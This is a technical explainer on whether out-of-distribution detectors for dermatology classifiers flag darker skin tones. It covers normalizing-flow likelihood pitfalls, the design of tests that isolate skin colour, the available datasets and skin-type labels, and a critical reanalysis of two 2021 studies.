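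A kernel density estimate places a small normal-shaped bump on every training image and averages them. For n training images with M features each,

p(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ (2πb²)^(−M/2) exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖² / 2b²)

and the OOD score is −log p(h). The bandwidth b sets the width of the bumps. When b is very small, the closest training image dominates the sum, and the score ranks images much as a nearest-neighbour distance does. When b is large, the bumps merge into one broad cloud, which may cover a new skin tone even if no training image is near it.

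### Density models of whole images

Density-based scores can also work on pixels directly, without a classifier. A normalizing flow is a network that turns an image x into a list of equally many numbers z = f(x), in such a way that the step can be reversed exactly. Training adjusts f so that the training images, once transformed, follow a standard normal distribution. The density of any image then comes from the change-of-variables formula:

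log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

The first term is the density of the transformed image under the normal distribution. The second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. If x were a single colour value with a training standard deviation of 4, the flow would learn f(x) = x/4. A shift of 6 would become z = 1.5, where the normal density is 0.13, and the correction would multiply it by 1/4 to give 0.032. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the same shift would become z = 4 and the corrected density would be 0.00009.

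Real flows chain together many reversible steps. In a common design, each step keeps some pixels fixed and uses them to predict a shift t and a scale s for the others:

y = (x + t) · exp(s)

The second term of the formula is then the sum of the s values, so training favors large ones. But large s values would push z far from zero unless t first cancels most of the pixel's value. The likelihood is therefore high whenever the fixed pixels predict the others accurately, as *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) points out.

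Another approach uses an autoencoder to compress and rebuild an image, and treats a high reconstruction error as a sign that the image is OOD. Smooth skin may be easy to rebuild whatever its colour, so this method could miss a new skin type.

### Why unfamiliar images can look more probable

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a model trained on one kind of image often gives other kinds a higher density, when it should give them a lower one. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured density in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a more probable image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits, while house numbers averaged only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the typical house number was more probable by a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300. A model trained on pictures of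 clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher density than new pictures of clothing. The problem also appeared in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and averaging five flows didn't help.

Part of the explanation is that house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution. In a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, a typical sample has a squared distance of about 3,072 from the centre. Images with the same average but half the spread have a squared distance of only about 768, so they get a higher density even though almost no training image looks like them. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed that moving pixels towards mid-grey raised an image's likelihood. An image of one constant colour had the highest likelihood,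 at 0.59 bits.

A density model could therefore assign a higher probability to an image in which a mole contrasts less with darker skin. This isn't certain, because darker skin also changes the average pixel value, which Nalisnick and colleagues held fixed in their analysis.

Large plain areas have a similar effect. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.85 between the share of black background pixels and the likelihood in the clothing experiment. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) compared likelihood with each image's size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was below −0.9, so images that compressed well almost always had a high likelihood.

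Kirichenko and colleagues traced this to the way flows make predictions. In a patch of uniform colour, a flow can predict each pixel well from its neighbours, even if it never saw that kind of image in training. A brown pixel surrounded by brown pixels is about as predictable as a pink one surrounded by pink, so a flow trained on light skin may assign smooth dark skin just as high a probability and fail to flag it as new.

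The plain skin can also outweigh an unusual lesion. If the lesion fills a tenth of a 224 by 224 pixel image, about 45,000 pixels are skin and 5,000 are lesion. Suppose each skin pixel needs 0.1 bits less than usual because the skin is smooth, while each lesion pixel needs 0.5 bits more because the lesion is unfamiliar. The skin then needs 4,500 fewer bits and the lesion 2,500 more, so the whole image looks more probable than a typical training image. Dark skin won't always be smoother in a photograph, since reflections and camera noise can add texture, but then the detector would be responding to the texture.

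In some models, brightness alone affects likelihood. *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan, U and colleagues, 2021) tested variational autoencoders on images of a single shade and found that likelihood was highest for nearly black and nearly white images and lowest for mid-grey ones. If the same pattern held for skin images, likelihood would fall from light to medium brown skin and then rise again, so a detector might flag medium tones and miss the darkest. The paper didn't test skin images, though, and many other features of a photograph affect its likelihood.

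Flipping the score so that high likelihood counts as OOD would miss OOD images that have low likelihood. In Serrà and colleagues' tests of Glow, the original score's AUROC was 8% for house numbers, 61% for traffic signs and 100% for random noise.

### What the corrections would do for skin

The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues subtracts the influence of the background. They train a second model of the same design on copies of the training images in which they have replaced a share of the pixel values at random, often 10–20%. This damages the objects but leaves the general background statistics, so the ratio

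LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

should mostly reflect the objects. A low ratio marks an image as OOD. The AUROC for digits against clothing rose from 9% to 99%, and for house numbers against CIFAR-10 from 10% to 93%.

In a skin image, though, the background is the skin around the lesion. If the correction works as intended, it cancels the pixels that show an unseen skin type and leaves the lesion. That would help with an unfamiliar disease, but a familiar mole on darker skin might still get a normal score. The cancellation relies on both models fitting the background equally well, which may not hold for a skin tone that was in neither model's training data. Some signal could therefore survive, but only because the two models' errors happened to differ.

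Serrà and colleagues instead correct for complexity. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the size of the losslessly compressed image and both terms are in bits per pixel value. Take a familiar image that needs 3.0 bits under the model and 3.2 when compressed, and a smoother, unfamiliar one that needs 2.0 and 1.5. Likelihood alone makes the second look more normal, but the corrected scores are −0.2 and 0.5, so the second is now the more anomalous. With Glow, the correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 8% to 95%. For CIFAR-100, a set of photographs much more like the training data, it rose only from 58% to 74%. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the idea to diffusion models, a newer type of image generator whose likelihoods also depend strongly on complexity.

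This correction removes the advantage that skin gets from being smooth. But if light and dark skin compress equally well, it subtracts the same amount from both and can't separate them. Detection then depends on whether the model learned to assign higher likelihood to light skin in particular, and Kirichenko and colleagues' findings suggest that a flow may learn little of this.

A typicality test flags images whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed one in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) gives the score for one image as |log p(x) − H|, where H is the average log-likelihood of familiar images. The test could catch dark skin that looks too smooth, but it might also flag a pale patient with a very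 faint lesion. If smoothness raises an image's likelihood and an unfamiliar colour lowers it, the two effects could cancel, and the test would miss the image.

Chauhan and colleagues correct for brightness by subtracting the log-likelihood that a perfect reconstruction would get. They also stretch each image's contrast so that the darkest 5% of its pixels become 0 and the lightest 5% become 1. This improved detection on ordinary image datasets, but the stretching could erase a difference in skin tone. For example, one greyscale image might show a mole with brightness 0.35 on skin at 0.75, and another might show a mole at 0.20 on skin at 0.40. If each mole fills a tenth of the frame, stretching turns both images into a black mole on white skin.

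The remaining approach fits the flow to a classifier's features instead of to pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues used features from a network trained on a large, general photograph collection. Flows trained on the features of face or house-number images separated those images almost perfectly from other datasets. When the flow was trained on CIFAR-10 features and house numbers were OOD, the AUROC was 73%, far better than that of a pixel-based flow but below the two corrected scores above.

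A feature-based flow can fit a distribution of any shape, so it might learn that dim lighting changes one combination of features and detect when pigment changes another. But if darker skin barely changes the features, a more flexible density model won't help, because it can't recover information the features have lost.

The most relevant medical comparison is by Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*. They fitted a normalizing flow to combined features from five stages of a classifier. On a benchmark of small medical images, the flow's AUROC was 93.8%, compared with 78.5% for a Gram-matrix score and 64.7% for the Mahalanobis distance. The classifier recognized organs in abdominal CT scans, and the OOD images included chest X-rays, blood cells and magnified skin lesions. Even the closest OOD images,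 CT scans from other angles, showed different shapes, whereas a new skin tone can leave every shape in the image the same.

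## How can skin colour be separated from camera, lighting and disease in a test?

Dark-skin photographs in a test often come from a different clinic than the training images, with a different camera and a different mix of diseases. A detector may respond to any of these differences. Researchers can also mean three different things by testing a detector on dark skin, and the same score can be a success in one test and a failure in another.

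### Three tests that are easily confused

In a new-disease test, the OOD images show diseases missing from the training set, and researchers split the results by skin tone. In a withheld-tone test, they remove a skin tone from the training set and treat it as OOD, but keep the diseases the same. In a false-flag test, the diseases are familiar and the classifier is supposed to work on dark skin, so flagging a dark-skinned patient as OOD counts as an error.

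Suppose OOD scores follow the bell-shaped curves used earlier. Images of familiar diseases on light skin have an average score of 0, and the threshold flags 5% of them. Suppose also that dark skin and a new disease each add 1 to the score.

| Images | Average score | Share flagged | AUROC against familiar diseases on light skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New disease, light skin | 1 | 26% | 76% |
| Familiar disease, dark skin | 1 | 26% | 76% |
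| New disease, dark skin | 2 | 64% | 92% |

In a new-disease test, each OOD group needs ID images of the same skin tone. If the ID images showed only light skin, the AUROC would be 92% for new diseases on dark skin and 76% for those on light skin. The dark-skin AUROC falls to 76% when the ID images also show dark skin, so the detector is no better at noticing new diseases on dark skin than on light skin. Even with matched skin tones, a new-disease test doesn't measure whether the detector would notice an unseen skin tone.

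The middle row of the table could come from either the withheld-tone test or the false-flag test. If dark skin was absent from training, the detector caught only 26% of the patients it should have flagged. If the classifier works well on dark skin, the detector needlessly referred 26% of dark-skinned patients, compared with 5% of light-skinned ones. Neither test measures the classifier's accuracy, so researchers have to report it separately.

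### What else changes along with skin colour

Stothers (2025), in *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation*, combined 754 images from six collections. A Brazilian collection supplied 44 of the 78 images of types V and VI, but only 2 of the 435 images of types I and II. A detector that gave every Brazilian photograph the same high score and every other photograph the same low score would flag 56% of the dark-skin images and under 1% of the light-skin ones. Its AUROC, with ties counted as half, would be 78%, even though it does not use skin colour.

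In *CAMEO*, a feature-based detector flagged 37% of 100 dark-skin images from the ISIC archive, compared with about 7% of familiar images. But the training images came from two practices, in Austria and Australia, and showed mostly early, flat lesions. The researchers attribute part of the difference to disease stage. A light-skin group from the same sources as the dark-skin images would have helped to separate the causes, but they had none. If the detector had also flagged 30% of such a group, skin tone could account for only about 7 of the 37 percentage points.

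Artefacts can mislead a detector even within one collection. When Bouzon and colleagues trained a network to recognize skin type from whole DDI photographs, it grouped images by surgical ink, rulers and moles. They had to crop the photographs to a patch of healthy skin to make the network rely on colour.

### Which images can researchers use?

The table lists four collections of ordinary photographs with skin-type labels.

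| Dataset | Source | Size | Skin types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) | Stanford clinics, 2010–2020 | 656 images, 570 patients | 208 images of I–II, 241 of III–IV, 207 of V–VI |
| DDI-2 | One US dermatology department, 2012–2022 | 665 images, 550 patients | Asian patients of various skin types |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Two online atlases | 16,577 images | Mostly light |
| Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN) | US volunteers | 6,517 images after cleaning, 3,061 patients | Varied but unbalanced |

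DDI is the dataset best suited to a withheld-tone test. For each lesion on skin of types V–VI, Daneshjou and colleagues looked for one on types I–II with the same biopsy diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and within 10 years in age. The diagnoses also had to fall within the same three years, because phone cameras improve. Where no exact match existed, they accepted a similar diagnosis. Clinic staff took the photographs from about six inches away, usually with a clinic phone, and dermatologists' ratings of photo quality didn't differ significantly between the groups.

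The researchers did not match the images on body site, so a detector might respond to palms and soles, where melanoma on dark skin is more common, rather than to skin colour. They also did not match the images of types III–IV to the others. Every lesion had been suspicious enough to biopsy, so the set provides little evidence about ordinary moles.

Fitzpatrick17k is much larger but less reliable. *CIRCLe* (2022) notes that its images vary in framing and lighting, and that some have watermarks. In *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024), two dermatologists checked 504 images and found that only 69.0% clearly showed the labelled disease and 3.4% had the wrong label. The collection also contains many near-duplicates, and *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* kept only 11,394 of the 16,577 images after removing them. If copies of a photograph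 end up in both the training set and the ID test set, the ID test images are unusually similar to the training images, which makes the detector's AUROC too high.

Google Research's *SCIN* project recruited volunteers through adverts on search-result pages. The volunteers sent in their own photographs, so the camera and lighting can vary from person to person. Kunwor and colleagues point out that SCIN and DDI can't be combined to measure how skin tone and unfamiliar disease interact. They scored DDI as benign or malignant and SCIN on broad disease categories, so the task would change along with the patients.

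Most other collections have too few dark-skin images or no skin-type labels. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* (Groh, 2021) lists ten public datasets without such labels and one, PAD-UFES-20, that has them for 579 of its 1,373 patients. *LesionTABE* (Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu, 2026) reports only nine images of types V and VI among 1,212 from PAD-UFES-20. PASSION, published in 2024, has many images of pigmented skin, but they come from sub-Saharan Africa. If the training images come from Europe, a test on PASSION changes the clinic, the camera and probably the diseases along with skin colour.

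Two newer datasets could help measure these other influences. Stanford University has annotated the DDI-2 photographs for rulers and surgical markings, so researchers can compare images with and without them. Practical Dermatology's *Multimodal "Toolkit" Enhances AI Detection of Skin Lesions* (2025) describes MILK10k as diverse in skin tone. MILK10k has 10,480 images, with a magnified image and an ordinary photograph of each lesion. Comparing a detector's scores for each pair would show how strongly it responds to the camera when the patient and the lesion stay the same.

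### How reliable are skin-type labels?

The Fitzpatrick scale originally relied on patients' own reports and covered only white skin. Types V and VI were added in 1988, according to *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021). Raters may consider more than skin. *Fairness is in the details* (2025), an audit of face photographs, gives examples of people with very light skin who were not classed as type I because they had dark eyes and hair.

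DDI's labels are probably the most reliable, because two dermatologists could consult notes from in-person visits. Their labels differed from the notes in under 1% of cases. *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) explains that for Fitzpatrick17k, two to five annotators from the company Scale AI agreed on a type from the photograph alone. These annotators were not dermatologists, but *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) cites earlier research in which such annotators were typically within one type of a dermatologist's label.

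Skin-type labels that are off by even one type matter in a withheld-tone test. If type V is withheld but annotators have labelled some type V images as type IV, those images stay in the training set. As in the earlier nearest-neighbour example, 20 such images among 1,000 could be enough to make type V look familiar to the detector.

ITA avoids disagreements between raters but is sensitive to lighting. In the earlier example of light skin, a dimmer lamp that lowered L from 70 to 55 would reduce the angle from 53° to 18°, which *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* categorises as "tanned".

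*Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (Benčević, Šojo and Galić, 2025) measured this effect on 10,000 computer-rendered skin images with known amounts of melanin and 18 kinds of lighting. Even with perfect lesion outlines, melanin explained only 50% of the variation in ITA. Adding the lighting condition raised this to 72%. Fitzpatrick types derived from ITA had a balanced accuracy of 29%, compared with about 17% for guessing among six types, although many errors were between neighbouring types.

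ITA is no more reliable on real photographs. Bouzon and colleagues found that it separated types V–VI from lighter types in DDI with a balanced accuracy of 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. *CAMEO* stopped using ITA groups after finding that many "dark" images were dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion. ISIC images sorted by ITA are therefore a poor basis for a withheld-tone test, since the "dark" group may be mostly dark photographs of light skin.

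There is still a good case for treating skin tone as continuous. The usual ITA categories divide skin between 10° and 55° into six groups but put everything at or below 10° into one. This grouping could hide cases like the earlier ones, in which an OOD score flags medium brown skin but misses the darkest skin.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) found that the average accuracy gap between the best and worst groups grew from 10.4 to 16.6 percentage points when they used six skin-tone groups instead of three. This is only limited evidence that the choice of groups matters, because splitting groups can never shrink such a gap, and small groups make it noisier. Plotting the OOD score against skin tone would avoid the choice of groups, but it needs a better measurement than ITA from an uncontrolled photograph,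 preferably a calibrated colour reading taken in the clinic.

### A test that isolates skin tone

Ideally, all the images come from one source. Researchers remove skin types V and VI, then train the classifier and fit the detector on the rest. Removing type IV as well would exclude type V images mislabelled as type IV. They set the threshold on some held-out light-skin images, then compare the dark-skin images with other held-out light-skin images matched for diagnosis, age, sex, body site and date. They should also check whether the network's pretraining data included dark skin, since a large photograph collection may contain many such images.

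DDI is too small to supply both the training images and the matched test groups, because setting aside the 208 matched light-skin images would leave only the 241 images of types III–IV for training. A practical compromise is to train on a larger collection without dark skin, then compare DDI's two matched groups. Both groups come from the same clinics, which are new to the model, so the source should affect them about equally. If the change of source pushes nearly every image past the threshold, the flag rates could be uninformative, but the AUROC between the groups could still show a difference.

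The results need confidence intervals, because the groups are small. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 57% on DDI's 207 dark-skin and 208 light-skin images has a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points, which just excludes the 50% expected by chance. With 50 images per group, the interval would be about ±11 points, and the same result could easily be luck. Some DDI patients have several photographs, so researchers should compute the interval by resampling patients instead of images.

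Results also vary between training runs. *CAMEO* trained an ordinary classifier five times, and its accuracy on recoloured images had a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Testing a detector on a single training run of that classifier may therefore give a misleading result.

### How realistic are recoloured images?

Even well-matched patients differ in more than skin tone. A test can instead compare an image with a copy in which only the healthy skin around the lesion is recoloured, so any change in the OOD score must come from the edit.

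One simple method shifts the lightness and yellowness of each pixel by the typical difference between two skin types. This keeps the skin's texture, but it also darkens hairs and reflections unless the software excludes them. Other methods use image generators. Paxton and colleagues review several methods of both kinds and note that neither kind guarantees correct colours. Generators can also alter the lesion's border or pigment, and they need examples of diseases on dark skin, which are scarce.

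*CAMEO* uses a more controlled test. Its software outlines the lesion, copies that area unchanged and paints the rest in a chosen skin tone, with slight noise, blur and a brightness gradient. An ordinary melanoma classifier's prediction changed for 19.8% of the combinations of image and skin tone. But the software's outlines matched those drawn by dermatologists poorly, with an average overlap (shared area divided by combined area) of 0.42. Some copies therefore probably painted over part of the lesion, which could itself have changed the prediction. Using the dermatologists' outlines would be an easy improvement.

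The painted texture can also affect a classifier's accuracy. An earlier version of the software filled the background with a single flat colour. A classifier trained on those images was right on 79% of the original photographs but only 56% of copies with textured backgrounds, where guessing would get 50%. An OOD detector could also respond to artificial texture or to the seam around the lesion. To check this, researchers could repaint light skin in another light tone. If the detector flags those copies as often as the dark ones, it is responding to the editing.

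Leaving the lesion untouched also makes the image less realistic. Pigment changes the colour of a real patient's lesion too, so a pink patch of eczema pasted onto dark brown skin may not look like any real case. The problem is probably smaller for a dark mole, but present methods are better for testing whether a detector responds to skin colour than for estimating how many real patients it would flag.

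Rendered images like those of Benčević and colleagues avoid the seam, because the software can change the melanin while keeping the lesion, hair and lighting fixed. But a detector trained on photographs might flag all of these images because they are simulations.

The choice of photographs to recolour is also limited. Stanford University forbids users to modify DDI images or make derivative works, so researchers would need permission to recolour them. HAM10000 is available, but Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues note that the colour and brightness of its images have already been altered.

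Recoloured copies are most useful alongside real dark-skin photographs. If a detector flags both, but doesn't flag light skin recoloured to another light tone, it is probably responding to skin colour. If it flags only the real photographs, the cause could be the colour of the lesion or some remaining difference between the patients. If it flags only the copies, the cause is probably the editing.

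## What have tests on darker skin found?

Only a few studies have tested OOD detectors on darker skin, and none shows how well a detector flags a skin type that was absent from training. Two studies from 2021 split their results by skin tone, but their OOD images showed unfamiliar diseases or came from unfamiliar cameras. In 2026, *CAMEO* reported OOD scores for dark skin itself, but it had no light-skin group from the same sources for comparison.

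### How subset scanning works

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) compared several detectors on three sets of OOD images. They took DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and fine-tuned it on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 magnified skin images with eight diagnoses. They withheld two of the diagnoses, dermatofibroma (a harmless firm bump) and vascular lesions, to serve as OOD sets of unfamiliar diseases. The third set came from SD-198, which has 6,584 photographs of 198 skin diseases, mostly taken with digital cameras and phones.

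Their own detector uses subset scanning, which searches each layer for the group of units whose activations are most unusual when taken together. This method could detect a change in a few features that a Mahalanobis distance would miss.

The detector first records every unit's activation on M familiar images. For a new image, it gives each unit a p-value:

p = (number of familiar images with an activation at least as high + 1) / (M + 1)

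If M is 99 and one familiar image has an activation at least as high as the new image's, p is 2/100, or 0.02. The detector drops p-values above a chosen limit, sorts the rest from smallest to largest, and scores the smallest one, then the smallest two, and so on. With the Berk–Jones statistic, a common choice for such scans, the score of the k smallest is

F(k) = k · ln(1 / p₍ₖ₎)

where p₍ₖ₎ is the largest p-value in the group. Suppose a layer has five units with p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.80. The scores for groups of one to five units are 4.6, 7.8, 9.7, 4.8 and 1.1, so the most unusual group is the first three and the layer scores 9.7. An image with evenly spread p-values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would score only 2.4. Thanks to the sorting, the detector checks five groups instead of all 31 possible ones, which makes the search feasible in a layer with thousands of units.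 The image's final score is the sum over eight layers.

These p-values are small only when an activation is unusually high. If darker skin mainly lowered activations, the p-values would be close to 1 and the scan would miss the change.

Kim and colleagues got their best results on SD-198 by altering the pixels before the scan, as ODIN does but much more strongly. They chose settings at which the ordinary confidence score dropped to an AUROC of 50%. Measuring that AUROC requires OOD images, although they describe the detector as needing no prior knowledge of them.

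With this change, the scan of all layers was the best at detecting a new kind of photograph, with an AUROC of 91.0% on SD-198, compared with 74.4% for maximum probability. It did worse than chance at detecting the withheld diseases, scoring 47.6% for dermatofibroma and 40.4% for vascular lesions, while maximum probability scored 80.9% and 73.2%.

One possible reason is that the later layers of a network trained on skin cancers keep little information beyond what distinguishes those cancers. Kunwor and colleagues counted how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours in feature space had the same label as the image. For a cancer-trained network, the share was 42 percentage points above chance on familiar images but only 6 points above on the mostly unfamiliar conditions in SCIN.

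### Results by skin tone

Kim and colleagues sorted the OOD images by ITA into light (above 41°), intermediate (28° to 41°) and dark (28° or below). The table gives the AUROC on SD-198 as a percentage.

| Score | Light (986 images) | Intermediate (1,278) | Dark (326) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 75.8 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| ODIN | 76.2 | 73.8 | 72.1 |
| Scan of output layer | 68.3 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
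| Scan of output layer after ODIN | 52.1 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| Scan of first layer after strong pixel change | 83.1 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| Scan of all layers after strong pixel change | 89.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |

Across six scores and three OOD sets, images of dark skin had the highest AUROC in 13 of 18 comparisons. Kim and colleagues conclude that detectors flag dark skin more readily, probably because the training data contained little of it.

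The count of 13 is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten of the 13 come from the withheld diseases, which had only 10 images of dermatofibroma and 9 of vascular lesions on dark skin, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 7 to 10 points. The comparisons also aren't independent. All six scores used the same images, so one or two odd photographs could change the result of several comparisons. On SD-198, which had 326 images of dark skin, dark skin ranked highest on three of the six scores, and the average difference between dark and light skin was close to zero.

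On SD-198, maximum probability and ODIN did slightly worse on dark skin than on light skin, while the two scans that included early layers did better. By the rough conversion used earlier, if the threshold is set to flag 5% of familiar images, maximum probability would flag about 26% of the light-skin photographs and 22% of the dark-skin ones, and the scan of all layers would flag about 55% and 64%. This fits the argument that a colour change can alter a network's features without lowering its confidence. But the scan would already flag over half of the light-skin photographs, which also differ from the training images in camera, lighting and disease, so skin tone adds at most a modest amount.

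### Does the rarity of dark skin explain the flags?

Rarity in the training data is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Kim and colleagues describe splitting only the OOD images by skin tone. If they compared every group with the same, mostly light-skinned ID images, dark skin could have raised the AUROC even if the model was no better at detecting the disease, as in the earlier example.

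The researchers did not compare dark-skin and light-skin images of familiar diseases. If the detector treats dark skin as unusual, the dark-skin images should score higher there too. The researchers probably had enough images to check this, since about 4% of the withheld-disease images showed dark skin, and a similar share of ISIC 2019 would be about 1,000 images.

The results for intermediate skin also fit poorly with the explanation that rarity in training drove the scores. Intermediate skin made up 23% of the withheld-disease images, so it was probably about six times as common in training as dark skin. If rarity drove the scores, they should rise clearly from intermediate to dark skin. But on SD-198, the result from scanning all layers rose by 2.7 points from light to intermediate skin and by only 0.3 from intermediate to dark.

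*A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) lists the usual cut-offs, by which an ITA of 10° to 27° corresponds to type IV, −30° to 10° to type V, and anything lower to type VI. The dark group therefore included everything from tan to black skin, and its AUROC could mainly reflect type IV.

Some of the group may not have had dark skin. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* sorted 17,728 ISIC images by ITA and classed 7.9% as types V and VI, including 215 melanomas on type VI and 8 on type V. Melanoma is rare on dark skin, so most of those 215 seem more likely to have been classed as type VI because of shadows, or because the area measured as skin included part of a dark lesion. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) used neural networks instead of pixel averages and estimated that under 1% of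 the people in ISIC 2020 were type V or VI. Its estimate was also under 1% for MILK10k, the collection that Practical Dermatology called diverse in skin tone.

A dim lamp that lowers ITA may also affect the detector by producing unusual activations in the early layers, which respond to simple properties such as brightness and edges.

One result does favour the researchers' explanation. For vascular lesions, the scan of all layers had an AUROC of 38.4% on light skin, 40.0% on intermediate skin and 78.7% on dark skin. Since it didn't detect the disease on light or intermediate skin, something else probably made the nine images of dark skin stand out, and a difference of about 40 points seems too large to be chance, even with nine images. But ISIC collections can include several images of one lesion, so the nine may come from fewer than nine patients. Many vascular lesions are also dark red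 or purple, so a slightly inaccurate lesion outline would make the surrounding skin seem darker than it is. For dermatofibroma, the AUROC rose only from 45.1% to 56.2%, which could easily be chance.

In the 2022 conference version of the paper, Kim and colleagues put more emphasis on how much the results for dark skin varied from layer to layer. Results for light and intermediate skin were similar across layers. The researchers suggest that the lack of dark skin in the training data may be partly responsible for the difference, though results from groups of 9 and 10 images would be unstable anyway.

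It is also unclear whether flagging these images would have prevented mistakes. *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets*, the source of the ITA method that Kim and colleagues used, found no trend in accuracy with ITA on two collections, ISIC 2018 and SD-136. This result suggests that extra flags on dark images would be a burden with no benefit, but ITA may often measure the lighting rather than skin tone, which could hide a real drop in accuracy on dark skin.

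### Detecting rare diseases on dark skin

In the other 2021 study, Google's *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues wanted a classifier to notice diseases too rare for it to learn. Their data came from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, where medical assistants took up to six photographs per case with ordinary digital cameras. The researchers treated the 26 diseases with at least 100 cases as familiar and the other 199 as outliers. They split the outliers so that no outlier disease in the test set had appeared in training.

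An older approach puts all the training outliers into one extra class, the "reject bucket". Roy and colleagues' method, hierarchical outlier detection, gives each of the 68 outlier diseases in the training set its own class. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score is the sum of the probabilities of these 68 classes. Suppose a patient has a disease that was in none of the classes, and the network spreads 70% of the probability over the 68 outlier classes, about 1% each. No single outlier class has a high probability, but the OOD score is 0.70.

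Training minimizes two losses at once:

L = L_fine + λ · L_coarse

L_fine is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct disease. L_coarse is the negative logarithm of the total probability given to the correct group of classes, familiar or outlier. For an outlier case, L_coarse rewards probability on any outlier class, which should help with diseases that don't resemble any particular one. Roy and Ren (2022), in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?*, report that combining the two terms works better than separating familiar from outlier cases first and classifying them afterwards.

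With λ = 0.1, a single network reached an AUROC of 79.4% for unseen diseases, compared with 75.6% for the reject bucket, 72.1% for maximum probability and 68.1% for the Mahalanobis distance. Raising λ to 1 reduced the AUROC to 71.3% and accuracy on familiar diseases from 74.0% to 50.5%. An ensemble of five networks with two kinds of pretraining, which the researchers call a diverse ensemble, had the highest AUROC, at 83.0%.

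The number of outlier diseases in training mattered a lot. The AUROC was 73.1% with 17 diseases and was still rising at 68 diseases. The method learns what rare diseases have in common by seeing many examples, and a developer applying it to unseen skin types would have far fewer types to train on.

Roy and colleagues then split the test cases by skin type and compared the diverse ensemble with a baseline of five reject-bucket networks.

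| Skin type | Familiar-disease cases | Unseen-disease cases | Baseline AUROC (%) | Diverse ensemble AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 209 | 127 | 75.1 | 82.9 |
| III | 364 | 249 | 78.2 | 84.3 |
| IV | 333 | 215 | 77.1 | 84.8 |
| V–VI | 28 | 18 | 77.3 | 94.3 |

The figure of 94.3% for types V–VI is striking, but it rests on 46 cases. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates how much an AUROC would vary from sample to sample. With A as the AUROC written as a fraction, and with n_out unseen-disease and n_in familiar-disease cases,

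SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_out − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_in − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_out · n_in)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) estimates the probability that two random unseen-disease cases both score above one random familiar case. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) estimates the probability that one random unseen-disease case scores above two random familiar ones.

For the diverse ensemble, A = 0.943, A² = 0.8892, Q₁ = 0.8921 and Q₂ = 0.9153, so

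SE² = (0.054 + 17 × 0.0029 + 27 × 0.0261) / 504 ≈ 0.0016

and the standard error is 0.040, or 4 percentage points. For the baseline, A = 0.773 and

SE² = (0.175 + 17 × 0.0325 + 27 × 0.0765) / 504 ≈ 0.0055

which gives 7.4 points.

A 95% interval of about two standard errors either side runs from 63% to 92% for the baseline and from 86% to 102% for the diverse ensemble. An AUROC can't exceed 100%, so the approximation works poorly with so few cases. Each unseen-disease case also accounts for up to 5.6 points of the AUROC, so one badly scored case could have lowered the ensemble's 94.3% to about 89%.

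The 17-point improvement over the baseline is probably real. It is about twice its standard error even if we treat the two results as independent, and both used the same cases, which usually makes the estimate of a difference more precise. But the size of the improvement is very uncertain, and Roy and colleagues warn against firm conclusions. The lower end of the ensemble's interval, 86%, is close to its results on the other skin types, so there is no sign that it was worse at detecting unseen diseases on dark skin than on other skin types, and only weak evidence that it was better.

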